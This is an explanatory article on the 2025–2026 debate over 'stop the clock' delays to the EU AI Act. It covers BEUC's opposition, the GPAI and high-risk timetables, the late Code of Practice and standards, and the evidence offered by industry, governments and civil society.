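# BEUC's opposition to "stop the clock" delays of the EU AI Act

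## BEUC, the AI Act and its deadlines

In mid-2025 technology companies and several EU governments asked the European Commission to postpone parts of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, opposed any delay, as did digital-rights groups and academics. The rules for general-purpose AI models (models that can be used for many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT or Gemini) began to apply on 2 August 2025 as planned. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as credit-scoring software, to December 2027 and August 2028.

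### What BEUC is

BEUC is a federation based in Brussels. It dates from 1962 and represents more than 40 independent national consumer organisations from over 30 European countries, according to *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), its response to a Commission consultation. The Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, adopt them. As a lobby, BEUC has no vote and can only try to persuade these bodies, for instance through public letters. More than 50 organisations, including BEUC, wrote to the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, on 9 July 2025 to warn against a delay, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act*.

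The EU is also BEUC's largest single funder. BEUC's *Financial Information* puts its 2024 income at about €6.8 million, with 35.2% from an EU operating grant and another 4.5% from projects funded by EU institutions. Project funding from foundations supplied 29.9%, and members' fees 27.6%. As a matter of policy, the Commission subsidises two of the four consumer federations it works with, and its *European and international consumer organisations* lists influencing EU policy among the federations' goals. In its 2026 consultation response, BEUC nevertheless argued against the Commission's proposal to postpone the high-risk rules.

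### The timetable as it stood in June 2025

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use, and general-purpose AI (GPAI) models according to their capabilities, as Marcelin and Killmayer (2025) explain in *AI Act implementation timeline*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for GPAI models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, when such models were attracting much attention, according to *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), an article on the legal-academic site Verfassungsblog. The law therefore has two sets of duties, each with its own dates and guidance documents, and much of the confusion in the 2025 debate came from mixing them up.

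The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* originally gave these dates:

- **2 February 2025:** the prohibitions on certain AI practices, together with the Act's definitions and a duty on companies to ensure that their staff understand AI.
- **2 August 2025:** the GPAI obligations. By the same day each member state had to name its supervisory authorities and adopt its own law on penalties.
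- **2 August 2026:** most of the remaining rules, including the duties for high-risk systems in sensitive uses, which Annex III of the Act lists. Creditworthiness and recruitment are two such areas. Transparency rules, for example on labelling AI-generated content, and general enforcement start here too.
- **2 August 2027:** the high-risk duties for AI built into products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices.

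In June 2025 the prohibitions already applied, the GPAI obligations were two months away, and the first high-risk duties were more than a year away. A call to "pause the AI Act" could have referred to any of the three remaining dates, and a good argument for moving one did not necessarily justify moving the others.

### What the general-purpose rules require

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the duties of every GPAI provider, meaning the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A provider must:

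- keep technical documentation on the model, including how it was trained and tested, and give it to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises GPAI models, on request;
- give documentation to companies that build the model into their own products, so that they understand its capabilities and limits and can meet their own duties under the Act;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting rightsholders' refusals to let others mine their work;
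- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers of genuinely open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary.

Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks that come with the most advanced capabilities and could affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society at large. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps by a computer). The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the Commission can designate models below the threshold as well, and that a provider must notify it within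 two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue at that point that its model does not deserve the label. If the argument fails, the provider must, under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
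- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Open-source release gives no exemption here.

The August 2025 deadline for these duties applied to companies that train large models. The Commission's working test for a GPAI model is training compute above 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, plus the ability to generate language or to generate images or video from text. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most European firms that use AI would fall far below that amount.

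### When a duty binds and when a regulator can fine

Companies must obey a duty from the date it *applies*, but authorities can investigate and punish violations only once *enforcement* starts. For GPAI models, the Act puts at least a year between the two dates. Its chapter on GPAI models has applied since 2 August 2025, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* exempts the article on fines from that date, so fines start on the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The Commission can then fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*.

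Three products show how this works under the timetable of June 2025.

| Product | Must comply from | Fines possible from |
|---|---|---|
| GPAI model released in June 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| GPAI model released in September 2025 | its release | 2 August 2026 |
| Credit-scoring system first sold in September 2026 | its first sale | its first sale |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* gives the June model's provider two extra years to comply, until August 2027, because the model was on the market before the GPAI obligations applied. The September model's provider must have the documentation, copyright policy and training summary in place from the first day, although the Commission cannot fine it for about eleven months.

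For the credit-scoring system, the high-risk duties and their enforcement were to start together, so there is no gap between them. The 2026 amendment moved the date for such systems to 2 December 2027. Under the original Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market before 2 August 2026 came under the Act only if its design changed significantly afterwards. A lender's scoring software sold in early 2026 and then left unchanged could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely, unless it was intended for public authorities, in which case it had until August 2030 to comply. If a postponement moves the cut-off along with the start date, every unchanged system sold in the meantime is also exempt, and part of the delay becomes permanent.

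The AI Act's duties on model providers applied for a year before the AI Office could fine companies for ignoring them. They had some effect in that time, but it is hard to say how much. The Commission announced in its FAQ that, during that year, the AI Office would treat providers who had signed up to the official guidance as acting in good faith even if they did not carry out every commitment at once. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* reports that the AI Office used the year to collect information from providers of the most advanced models and to hold "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they handled risk. This is the Commission's own account, and it gives no example of a provider changing a practice. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information or access to a model, require measures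 against a risk, impose fines, or have a model withdrawn from the market.

This weakened the arguments both for and against a delay in mid-2025. Companies that wanted the GPAI date moved were asking for relief from duties that applied only to new models and carried no fines for another year. Consumers stood to lose less from a short GPAI pause than if full enforcement had been about to begin.

### The Code of Practice and the harmonised standards

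The Act states duties in general terms. For example, it requires a GPAI provider to assess systemic risks but does not specify which tests to run or how often. Two kinds of document are supposed to supply these details, and both were behind schedule in the summer of 2025.

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code of Practice for GPAI models with input from over 1,000 interested parties, including model providers, small businesses, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Providers that sign the voluntary Code can show that they meet their GPAI obligations by following it, while those that don't sign have to convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

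The Code has three chapters. The transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model and marks which entries are for the AI Office, for national authorities or for companies building on the model. The copyright chapter commits signatories, among other things, to using web crawlers that obey robots.txt, the file that lists what automated visitors may collect from a website. Both chapters apply to all GPAI providers. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It asks providers to set in advance the level of risk they will accept, to assess the model against a list of risks that includes chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to add safeguards until the model meets their own criteria. It also requires them to allow in external evaluators, a provision Verfassungsblog calls controversial.

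The experts began drafting in July 2024, and the Act required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025. Three drafts failed to satisfy the parties, as Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) recount in *The European Union's AI code of practice*. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late and 23 days before the GPAI obligations applied on 2 August. The AI Office and the board of member states published their assessment of the Code's adequacy on 1 August. Providers had a fair complaint about the short notice, but the Code was available before the obligations applied.

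Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities take it to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. The presumption holds only once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. In May 2023 the Commission asked two bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the AI Act by 30 April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In June 2025, Marcelin and Killmayer cited press reports that the work would run into 2026. They also cited the view of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, that publication before August 2026 was crucial because the high-risk duties would start then.

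In 2025, the Code was meant for GPAI models and the standards for high-risk systems. The missing standards were therefore a serious concern for the August 2026 deadline but had almost no bearing on the August 2025 one. The Act also foresees standards for GPAI models, but Marcelin and Apraxine expected those only in a few years, and providers can rely on the Code until then. People often missed this distinction in public debate. *Will the EU delay enforcing its AI Act?*, a July 2025 Reuters explainer about the GPAI deadline, first gives the late Code as a reason for companies' uncertainty, then quotes the technology lobby CCIA Europe, which wanted the clock stopped for "as long as necessary standards remain unavailable or delayed". A reader could easily conclude that the GPAI rules depended on the missing standards.

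### Where "stop the clock" came from

To "stop the clock" on a law is to postpone the dates from which its existing duties apply. The phrase entered the AI debate from environmental and social policy. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/794* (2025), adopted on 14 April 2025, gave large companies that had not yet begun reporting on sustainability, and smaller listed companies, two more years to start. It also postponed by one year the first duties under a separate "due diligence" law, which requires big companies to look for human-rights and environmental harm in their operations and supply chains. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts 'Stop the clock' directive* (2025) describes the directive as the first "omnibus" of the Commission's new term, meaning a single bill that amends several existing laws.

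The directive gives two reasons for the delay. The first is that the Commission was already working on simpler reporting rules, and companies should not spend money preparing for duties that might soon change. The second, which concerns due diligence, is that companies should have time to take account of guidelines the Commission had yet to issue. The second reason applies fairly well to AI, since missing guidance was the main complaint there too. The first applies less well, because in June 2025 the Commission had not yet proposed any rewrite of the AI Act that companies could wait for.

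In a note for a meeting of EU ministers on 6 June 2025, Poland proposed postponing the AI Act and other digital laws where technical standards were not yet available, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table*. Bertuzzi added that this approach had already been used in sustainability law and that the Commission was considering it.

Opponents of a pause drew on the same precedent. The *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* of 9 July 2025, published by the digital-rights network EDRi, said that the first omnibus had already drawn wide criticism for targeting environmental safeguards. Opponents could later also point to a second sustainability law, approved by EU governments, that sharply reduced the number of companies covered. According to ESG Today's *EU States Give Final Approval to Omnibus Package*,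 the final cuts went much further than the Commission had first proposed. Many of the companies that had received extra time to prepare for the reporting rules no longer had to report.

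## The case for a pause

Many of the companies that asked for a pause also wanted lighter rules, and some openly linked the two. On 3 July 2025 the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of European companies led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst, published an open letter to the Commission. The signatories included executives of Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Mistral, Philips and TotalEnergies. They asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on both the GPAI obligations and the high-risk duties, so that companies could prepare and the EU could simplify the rules further.

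Kroet (2025), in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*, reported "more than 40" signatories, including Siemens, while Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported nearly 50. The list now on the initiative's website has 58 names, several of them from trade associations, and includes Siemens Energy but not Siemens.

Most of these companies use AI but do not build large models. Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, are exceptions. The GPAI obligations partly benefit a bank or a carmaker, because they entitle it to documentation from model providers. The signatories wanted the GPAI date postponed because the Code was still missing, but they did not address the fact that companies would then have to wait longer for this documentation.

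### What other companies wanted

CCIA Europe, whose members include Alphabet, Apple and Meta (Reuters, *Tech lobby group urges EU leaders to pause AI Act*), set no fixed length for a pause. On 26 June, as EU leaders met in Brussels, it urged them to postpone implementation "until all missing elements are in place" (*AI Act*, 2025). *Making the Apply AI Strategy work* (2025), its response to a Commission consultation earlier that month, had listed some of these elements: the Code, the Commission's guidelines on the GPAI rules, and the template for the training-data summary, all of which GPAI providers needed. CCIA Europe separately asked the Commission to postpone requirements for which standards were late, and to give companies time to correct good-faith mistakes before penalising them.

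Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, on 6 June, Helzer and Torres (2025) supported a delay but also argued that the Act's definitions and obligations were too vague. They complained that the heaviest burdens fell on developers of general-purpose models, most of them American, and that Europe could lose access to tools its businesses depend on. A finished Code might have resolved some of the vagueness, but shifting the burden would have required amending the Act.

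Startup founders and investors wrote their own letter asking for "a well-calibrated pause". They worried partly about competition within Europe. Julia Elf, cofounder of the startup Elfcare, argued in Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) that big companies could afford lawyers and compliance staff, while startups might move elsewhere. This worry is reasonable, since fixed compliance costs weigh more on small firms. But it applies mostly to the high-risk rules, because few startups train models large enough to fall under the GPAI obligations.

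### What governments wanted

Poland, which then chaired the Council, put the idea on the ministers' agenda, but its note was fairly tentative. The Council of the European Union's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025) collects stakeholders' ideas "for further analysis", and the suggestion to stop the clock is one entry in a long table. The note also lists 13 industry associations that attended a Polish roundtable on simplification in April, none of which is a consumer organisation.

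Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy minister for digital affairs, then promoted a pause for parts of the Act at the ministers' meeting on 6 June, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. But Standerski opposed an unconditional pause, telling Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready* that any delay should depend on finishing the compliance tools. Standerski saw a problem with both ways of setting the new date, because a date tied to the standards may never come and a fixed one, say six months later, may arrive before the standards are ready.

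Standerski was willing to pause the GPAI rules too if the Code was not ready. But the Commission did not plan to propose amendments until the last quarter of 2025, after those rules were due to start applying. As a stopgap, Standerski suggested an informal agreement that the Commission would not take member states to court for failing to implement the rules. This probably would not have helped model providers, because the GPAI obligations bind them directly.

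Other governments differed on how much to postpone:

- **Czech Republic:** Jan Kavalírek, a deputy minister, asked for two years. Andrews, in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, understood this to cover everything not yet in force, but heise online's *AI Regulation* reported that it covered only some of those parts.
- **Germany:** Digital minister Karsten Wildberger was "very open" to reviewing an extension because the standards were late, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2025).
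- **Sweden:** Ulf Kristersson was the first head of government to call for a pause, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). The prime minister told the Swedish parliament that it was confusing to bring the Act into force without common standards, as Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?* recounts.
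- **Spain:** Minister Óscar López supported simplification but not a pause. Andrews quotes the minister as saying that the task was "synchronizing our clocks".

By autumn the GPAI obligations had started to apply, and governments had narrowed their arguments to high-risk systems. Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, defended a pause on 10 October because the high-risk standards were late. "If they can't comply, what's the point?" she asked of companies in an interview with Stieffatre for *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. The article also lists the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal as supporters. In November France and Germany backed a one-year delay to the high-risk rules, as Brandstätter (2025) reported in *12-month delay for EU AI Act’s high-risk regime*. The Champions letter had asked for a two-year delay to these rules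 and one other set.

### Virkkunen and McNamara

Only the Commission could propose a change to the dates. At the June meeting, Commissioner Virkkunen told ministers that postponing parts of the Act should remain an option in case the standards and guidelines came too late. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission's internal discussions then concerned only the high-risk rules.

Virkkunen also warned, as Andrews reports, that the debate itself had created uncertainty and made companies less willing to engage with the process. Some in industry agreed. Tomasz Snażyk, head of the Polish business group AI Chamber, wanted the EU to either impose the rules or stop the clock, according to AzVision's *EU’s waffle on artificial intelligence law creates huge headache* (2025), a repost of a Politico article. So the calls for a pause caused some of the uncertainty that companies complained about.

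Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal MEP who co-chairs the European Parliament's monitoring group on the Act, asked what Virkkunen intended to postpone and for how long. He considered a delay acceptable but warned that a long one would deprive the law of the momentum it needs to work (Duball, *Navigate 2025*).

### The argument and its evidence

Most of these requests rest on roughly the same argument:

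1. Companies cannot comply with the Act's general duties until standards and guidance explain how.
2. The standards and guidance are late.
3. If companies have to comply in a rush, Europe loses investment and competitiveness.
4. Therefore the EU should move the dates.

The second premise was true in June 2025. The third has the least evidence. CCIA Europe cited a Commission projection that AI will add €3.4 trillion to the EU economy by 2030, but that figure doesn't measure how much the Act puts at risk or how much a delay would save.

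Helzer and Torres give more specific numbers, which they attribute to the EU's own impact assessment. A small firm developing high-risk systems could face €300,000–€400,000 in initial costs, plus €29,277 a year for each system. These are large sums for a startup, but a delay would only postpone them unless finished standards make compliance cheaper or the EU uses the time to cut the requirements.

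They also compare the 13.5% of EU enterprises that used AI in 2024 with the 98% of American small businesses that use at least one AI-enabled tool. The second measure is much looser. Besides, none of the Act's duties applied in 2024, so companies could at most have been reacting to rules they expected.

The most quoted figure came from a survey that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sponsored and published in February 2025. Amazon's *AI adoption outpaces early mobile phone uptake* reports that 68% of European businesses struggled to understand their responsibilities under the Act. Reuters gave the share as more than two-thirds when it reported CCIA Europe's appeal. The businesses that struggled planned to invest 28% less in AI over the next year than those that understood the rules.

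The research consultancy Strand Partners surveyed 1,000 business leaders and 1,000 members of the public across the EU, the UK and Switzerland, according to Nolan (2025) in *‘Two-tier’ AI economy is emerging between startups and corporations*. Those figures may be per country. Strand Partners' *Detailed Methodology* for the previous year's edition describes 1,000 business leaders in each market. The firm recruited them through online panels and weighted the sample to correct imbalances.

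The AWS-sponsored survey found that 42% of businesses consistently used AI in 2024, about three times the official EU figure that Helzer and Torres cite. AWS had a stake in the answer because it sells AI services and Amazon belongs to CCIA Europe, as Stieffatre notes in *‘AI Act’*. The sample or the questions may also have favoured AI users.

The 28% gap doesn't show that confusion about the Act reduced investment. A firm with little interest in AI will probably read less about the AI Act and also plan to spend less on AI. AWS also reported that compliance takes 40% of IT spending, but hardly any of the AI Act applied at the time, so most of that cost must come from other rules.

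The survey is decent evidence that many managers found the Act hard to follow in early 2025, but better guidance could also fix that problem without a delay. The survey also cannot show any harm from the Code's lateness, because the Code was not due until May.

### Were the general-purpose rules ready?

For GPAI models, the first premise is doubtful. Caroli and Uuk (2025) replied to the companies in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* on 10 July, hours before the Commission published the Code. Neither was neutral, because Laura Caroli had worked on the Act as an adviser in the European Parliament, and Risto Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, had taken part in the Code's drafting process.

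Caroli and Uuk mainly argue that the duties are in Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, which companies had been able to read since mid-2024, and that the Code is only one way to meet them. They add that model providers had met the drafters in workshops closed to civil society, and that participants saw an overview of the final text on 3 July, the day of the Champions letter. The strictest duties apply to only a handful of companies, many of which had already published their own safety frameworks.

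This is convincing on the law, but they declared the tools ready a little early. The Commission published its guidelines on 18 July and the template for the training-data summary on 24 July. A company about to launch a model had nine days with a form the Act required it to use. Its legal department could reasonably worry about this even without the prospect of a fine, since customers and investors may ask whether the company complies with the law.

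Still, all three documents that CCIA Europe had listed as missing were available by 2 August. The remaining complaint was about short notice, and the later start of enforcement largely addressed it, because anyone who needed a few more months to prepare the paperwork faced little risk. A two-year pause is difficult to justify on those grounds.

### Why the case is stronger for high-risk systems

Harmonised standards are voluntary too, so in principle Caroli and Uuk's legal point also applies to the high-risk rules. In practice, companies depend on the standards much more. Without a standard, a provider must prove separately that it meets each of the Act's technical and organisational requirements, as Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) explains. A large AI developer can probably do that for a few models, but a small maker of recruitment software may not have the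 staff.

In 2025 the high-risk rules also had no equivalent of the Code, and no one-year gap between when they applied and when fines could begin. Some of the duties affect how a company builds its product, so a company that learns late what the standard requires of its training data may have to redo part of the work. In the summer of 2025, companies could expect at best one year to find out what compliance meant and put it into practice across their suppliers, according to *A view from Brussels*, a commentary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

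Regulators could have kept the dates and enforced the rules leniently at first. Eduardo Ustaran, a privacy lawyer at the firm Hogan Lovells, told Andrews that data protection authorities had taken this approach after two court rulings disrupted international transfers of personal data. For high-risk systems, though, many national authorities would have had to be equally lenient, and companies could not have counted on that.

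So there was a good case for moving the high-risk dates if the standards stayed late, which is close to what Virkkunen said in June. That case supports a limited delay better than an open-ended one. The Verfassungsblog article warns that a provider who lacks a standard today may still lack it seventeen months later. At a round table in September 2025, which Stieffatre describes, some member states asked for any pause to be "limited and targeted". Expecting a pause can also slow preparations. The round table's host, the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, warned of a "vicious circle" in which talk of a pause leads governments to put off appointing the authorities meant to enforce the Act.

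## BEUC's case against delay and its allies

### The letter of 9 July 2025

Six days after the companies' letter, BEUC, EDRi and 41 other organisations sent an open letter to Commissioners Virkkunen, Stéphane Séjourné (industrial strategy) and Valdis Dombrovskis (the economy and simplification of EU law). Nine individuals, most of them academics, also signed. Kroet's figure of more than 50 organisations probably includes these individuals, since Stieffatre counted 43 associations in *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*.

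The signatories opposed "any attempt to delay or re-open the AI Act". They wanted the Commission to focus on enforcing the law, and to back any proposed change with evidence, an impact assessment and a public consultation. They also asked it to set up the Advisory Forum, through which the Act gives civil society a formal role in implementation. More than 30 organisations had sent recommendations for the forum in July 2024, but a year later it did not exist. The Commission had also withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have harmonised liability rules for harm caused by AI. EDRi and the other signatories therefore saw the talk of a pause as part of a wider retreat.

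### On time, but stronger

The letter does not mention 2 August 2025, but its signatories opposed delaying any part of the Act, which includes the GPAI obligations. BEUC's defence of that date likewise follows from its general opposition to delay.

BEUC also criticised the Code in *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), published on 1 April. It thanked the drafters for their openness but found "significant shortcomings" that would harm consumers. Its two main complaints concerned transparency and the list of systemic risks. CDT Europe, the digital-rights group that later hosted the September round table, had explained the problem with the list two weeks earlier in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). The Act's definition of systemic risk covers fundamental rights, but the draft's main list left out discrimination and harm to privacy.

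The July signatories went further and complained that industry had heavily influenced the Code. Model providers did have their own workshops with the drafters. Civil society groups also had one on 24 March, which BEUC welcomed, so they had some access, but less than the providers.

Companies could reply that a Code with such shortcomings needed more time. BEUC did not ask for any, and by April it accepted that the final version could not change much. Its position makes sense if imperfect guidance delivered on time is better than pausing the duties themselves, but it risks making a weak Code the normal way to comply.

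### Was there evidence for a delay?

The signatories welcomed efforts to make EU digital law clearer and more coherent, but they saw no "credible evidence" that deregulation was necessary or would work. BEUC made a similar complaint in February 2026 about the AI Omnibus, the amendment to the Act that the Commission had proposed in November 2025. BEUC objected that the Commission had not carried out an impact assessment, contrary to its own lawmaking guidelines.

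The Commission did collect some evidence. It lists a public consultation, a call for evidence, a "reality check" at which participants described their experience with the Act, and a panel of small and medium-sized firms. Outside the Commission, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* also examined practical problems, using 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, startups, associations and civil society groups. But that research looked for ways to simplify compliance that the Act already offers, so evidence of problems is not necessarily evidence for reopening it.

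Consultations like these mostly show what companies find difficult. An impact assessment would also have compared a delay with the alternatives and estimated what consumers would lose, so BEUC has a good point about procedure. The best objection is that the high-risk standards were clearly missing, and a full assessment would have taken months of the little time left before August 2026.

The first omnibus supports BEUC here. In July the signatories mentioned that the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, was examining how the Commission had prepared it. Euronews (2025) reported in November that the Ombudsman had found maladministration in how the Commission had reopened sustainability, agriculture and migration laws, because it fell short on evidence and transparency. The finding made the demand for an impact assessment harder to dismiss as a delaying tactic,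 although it did not cover the AI Act.

### Would a delay lead to wider cuts?

The signatories also feared that reopening the Act would undo compromises that lawmakers had spent years negotiating. In its February 2026 paper, coordinated by policy officer Cláudio Teixeira, BEUC describes the Act as "a careful balance of interests" that the Commission's proposal could overturn.

In July the signatories warned that even "targeted changes" could weaken protections, and the fear proved justified in November, when the Commission proposed other amendments along with the new dates. One amendment would let companies that decide their own system is not really high-risk skip registering it in a public database. BEUC considered registration the only transparency safeguard against companies misusing this exemption from the high-risk rules.

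Still, the EU could have changed only the dates, as it did with sustainability reporting in April 2025, although it later cut those rules too. The compromise that set the AI Act's dates also assumed that the standards would exist. On the original schedule, companies would have had about fifteen months to prepare for the high-risk duties. Once the standards were late, keeping the original dates also shifted the balance against companies.

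BEUC opposed changes that weaken the Act, but it welcomed the plan to give the AI Office more supervisory powers, provided the office got enough staff and money.

### Who delayed the standards?

The most serious accusation in the July letter is that industry was "mainly" responsible for delaying the standards, and that some companies now wanted to use this delay to postpone the law. BEUC repeated the accusation in February 2026, citing the July letter. For industry's influence on the standards, the letter cites *Bias baked in* (January 2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The public evidence for the accusation therefore comes largely from one report, published before the first deadline had passed.

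CEN and CENELEC write the standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. They do not publish its membership, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee and added a few from other online sources. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, or 55% in total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

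This method has limits. The group could not confirm every membership, and the Commission told it that more than 200 experts took part. By May 2025 there were over 300, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025). Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online, but consultants may have more reason than civil servants to advertise their membership.

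The European Commission, however, later told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, according to a questionnaire from the committee's own inclusiveness group. The Commission did not give a response rate, and some of the independents may be consultants, whom Corporate Europe Observatory counted separately. In January 2025, the Commission had told the campaigners that industry was still in the majority.

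Large companies probably had more influence than even the 55% suggests. A company with offices in several countries can join the standards body in each of them. These national bodies can vote, while the groups that officially represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment cannot. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for BEUC, remembered one company's expert defending a comment by a colleague from another country.

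But companies could influence the standards without making them late. Corporate Europe Observatory's main example of delay is a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. According to an expert on the committee, large American technology companies wanted to use it for the Act's quality-management requirements. Others objected that the standard deals with an organisation's processes and risks, while the Act deals with products and the risks they pose to people. The Commission agreed with the objectors. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that companies caused such delays on purpose.

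The work would have started earlier if the companies had dropped their proposal sooner, so they bear some blame, though they may simply have preferred a standard they already used. The quality-management draft was among the first to reach public consultation in late 2025, so this dispute cannot explain why other drafts took longer.

In September 2025, the committee itself gave member states three reasons for the delay, in a presentation that the Council of the EU circulated as *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). It said that the subject was complex and new, that consensus took time, and that many of the experts had never written a standard. This account is also self-interested, but plausible. The Commission also made its request more than a year before the Act's final text appeared, and replaced that request in 2025. When its officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found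 problems with the level of detail, the scope and the way the standards fitted together.

Some of the delay may come from the broad participation that civil society wanted. In October 2025 the standards bodies reduced that participation somewhat, aiming to have the standards by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip the final vote if the public consultation went well. MLex reported in *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) that several key people involved opposed the decision.

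Corporate Europe Observatory took its concerns about secrecy and industry dominance to the Ombudsman in July 2025. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission but suggested ways to make standard-setting more transparent. She did not examine who caused the delay, and outsiders have little chance of finding out because the committee's minutes and its members' affiliations remain confidential.

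"Mainly responsible" is therefore too strong for the available evidence. Even if it were true, refusing to move the dates would also hurt companies that had no part in the delay. Those who wrote the standards and those who wanted a pause do overlap somewhat. Philips, which signed the Champions letter, and Amazon, a member of CCIA Europe, each had two people on the committee. But Corporate Europe Observatory found only one representative for most of the European companies it identified.

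The alternatives to a delay gave BEUC a better argument. The Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself if the standards are missing or inadequate. Karen Yeung, a law professor who signed the July letter, and a co-author argue that the Commission should do this for politically contested digital products, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. BEUC had already argued in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that the EU should not delegate lawmaking to standards bodies.

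In April 2025 a spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the Commission might consider temporary alternatives. It later told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications but could issue guidance. Either would have taken time to write, and a company that designed its product around one might have had to change it again when the standards arrived. *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, by the German industry association Bitkom, called for 24 more months for the high-risk duties and, wherever possible, standards based on existing industry practice.

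### What would consumers lose?

In its February 2026 paper, BEUC argues that a delay leaves consumers exposed to high-risk systems for longer. It adds that people who do not know AI is involved in a decision cannot ask for an explanation or complain to an authority, and may not notice a practice that the Act already prohibits. BEUC applies the same argument to AI-generated content, for example in advertising and influencer marketing.

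The best objection is that other laws already protect consumers to some extent. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, companies must tell people about significant decisions made solely by automated means, and people can contest those decisions. Discrimination in lending or hiring is illegal with or without AI. But the GDPR rule is of limited use if an employee makes the final decision with the help of an AI system, and the AI Act covers many such cases. The Act also requires checks before a product is sold, whereas a consumer can usually complain only afterwards.

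BEUC does not estimate how many people a delay would harm. As evidence that the danger is real, Corporate Europe Observatory points to biased algorithms that wrongly accused thousands of people of benefit fraud in countries including the Netherlands and Australia. It is less clear how much of this harm the high-risk rules would prevent. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could follow every step of a standard and still sell a system that discriminates. If the standards are as weak as the campaigners fear, consumers lose less from waiting for them.

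A later start date also exempts systems sold during the delay, as long as they are not changed. This is a stronger argument, but BEUC does not make it in its section on the timeline. None of this applies to the GPAI obligations, which help consumers more indirectly, by giving better information to regulators and to companies that build on the models.

### Who would gain from a delay?

BEUC doubts that the Commission's proposals would make European companies more competitive. It expects them to benefit mainly the companies that already dominate the data industry, "and these are all but European". Corporate Europe Observatory made a similar argument in July 2025, when its campaigner Bram Vranken called delay part of "Big Tech's lobby playbook". The Reuters report that quoted him (Chee, 2025) lists Google and Meta among the companies that wanted a delay.

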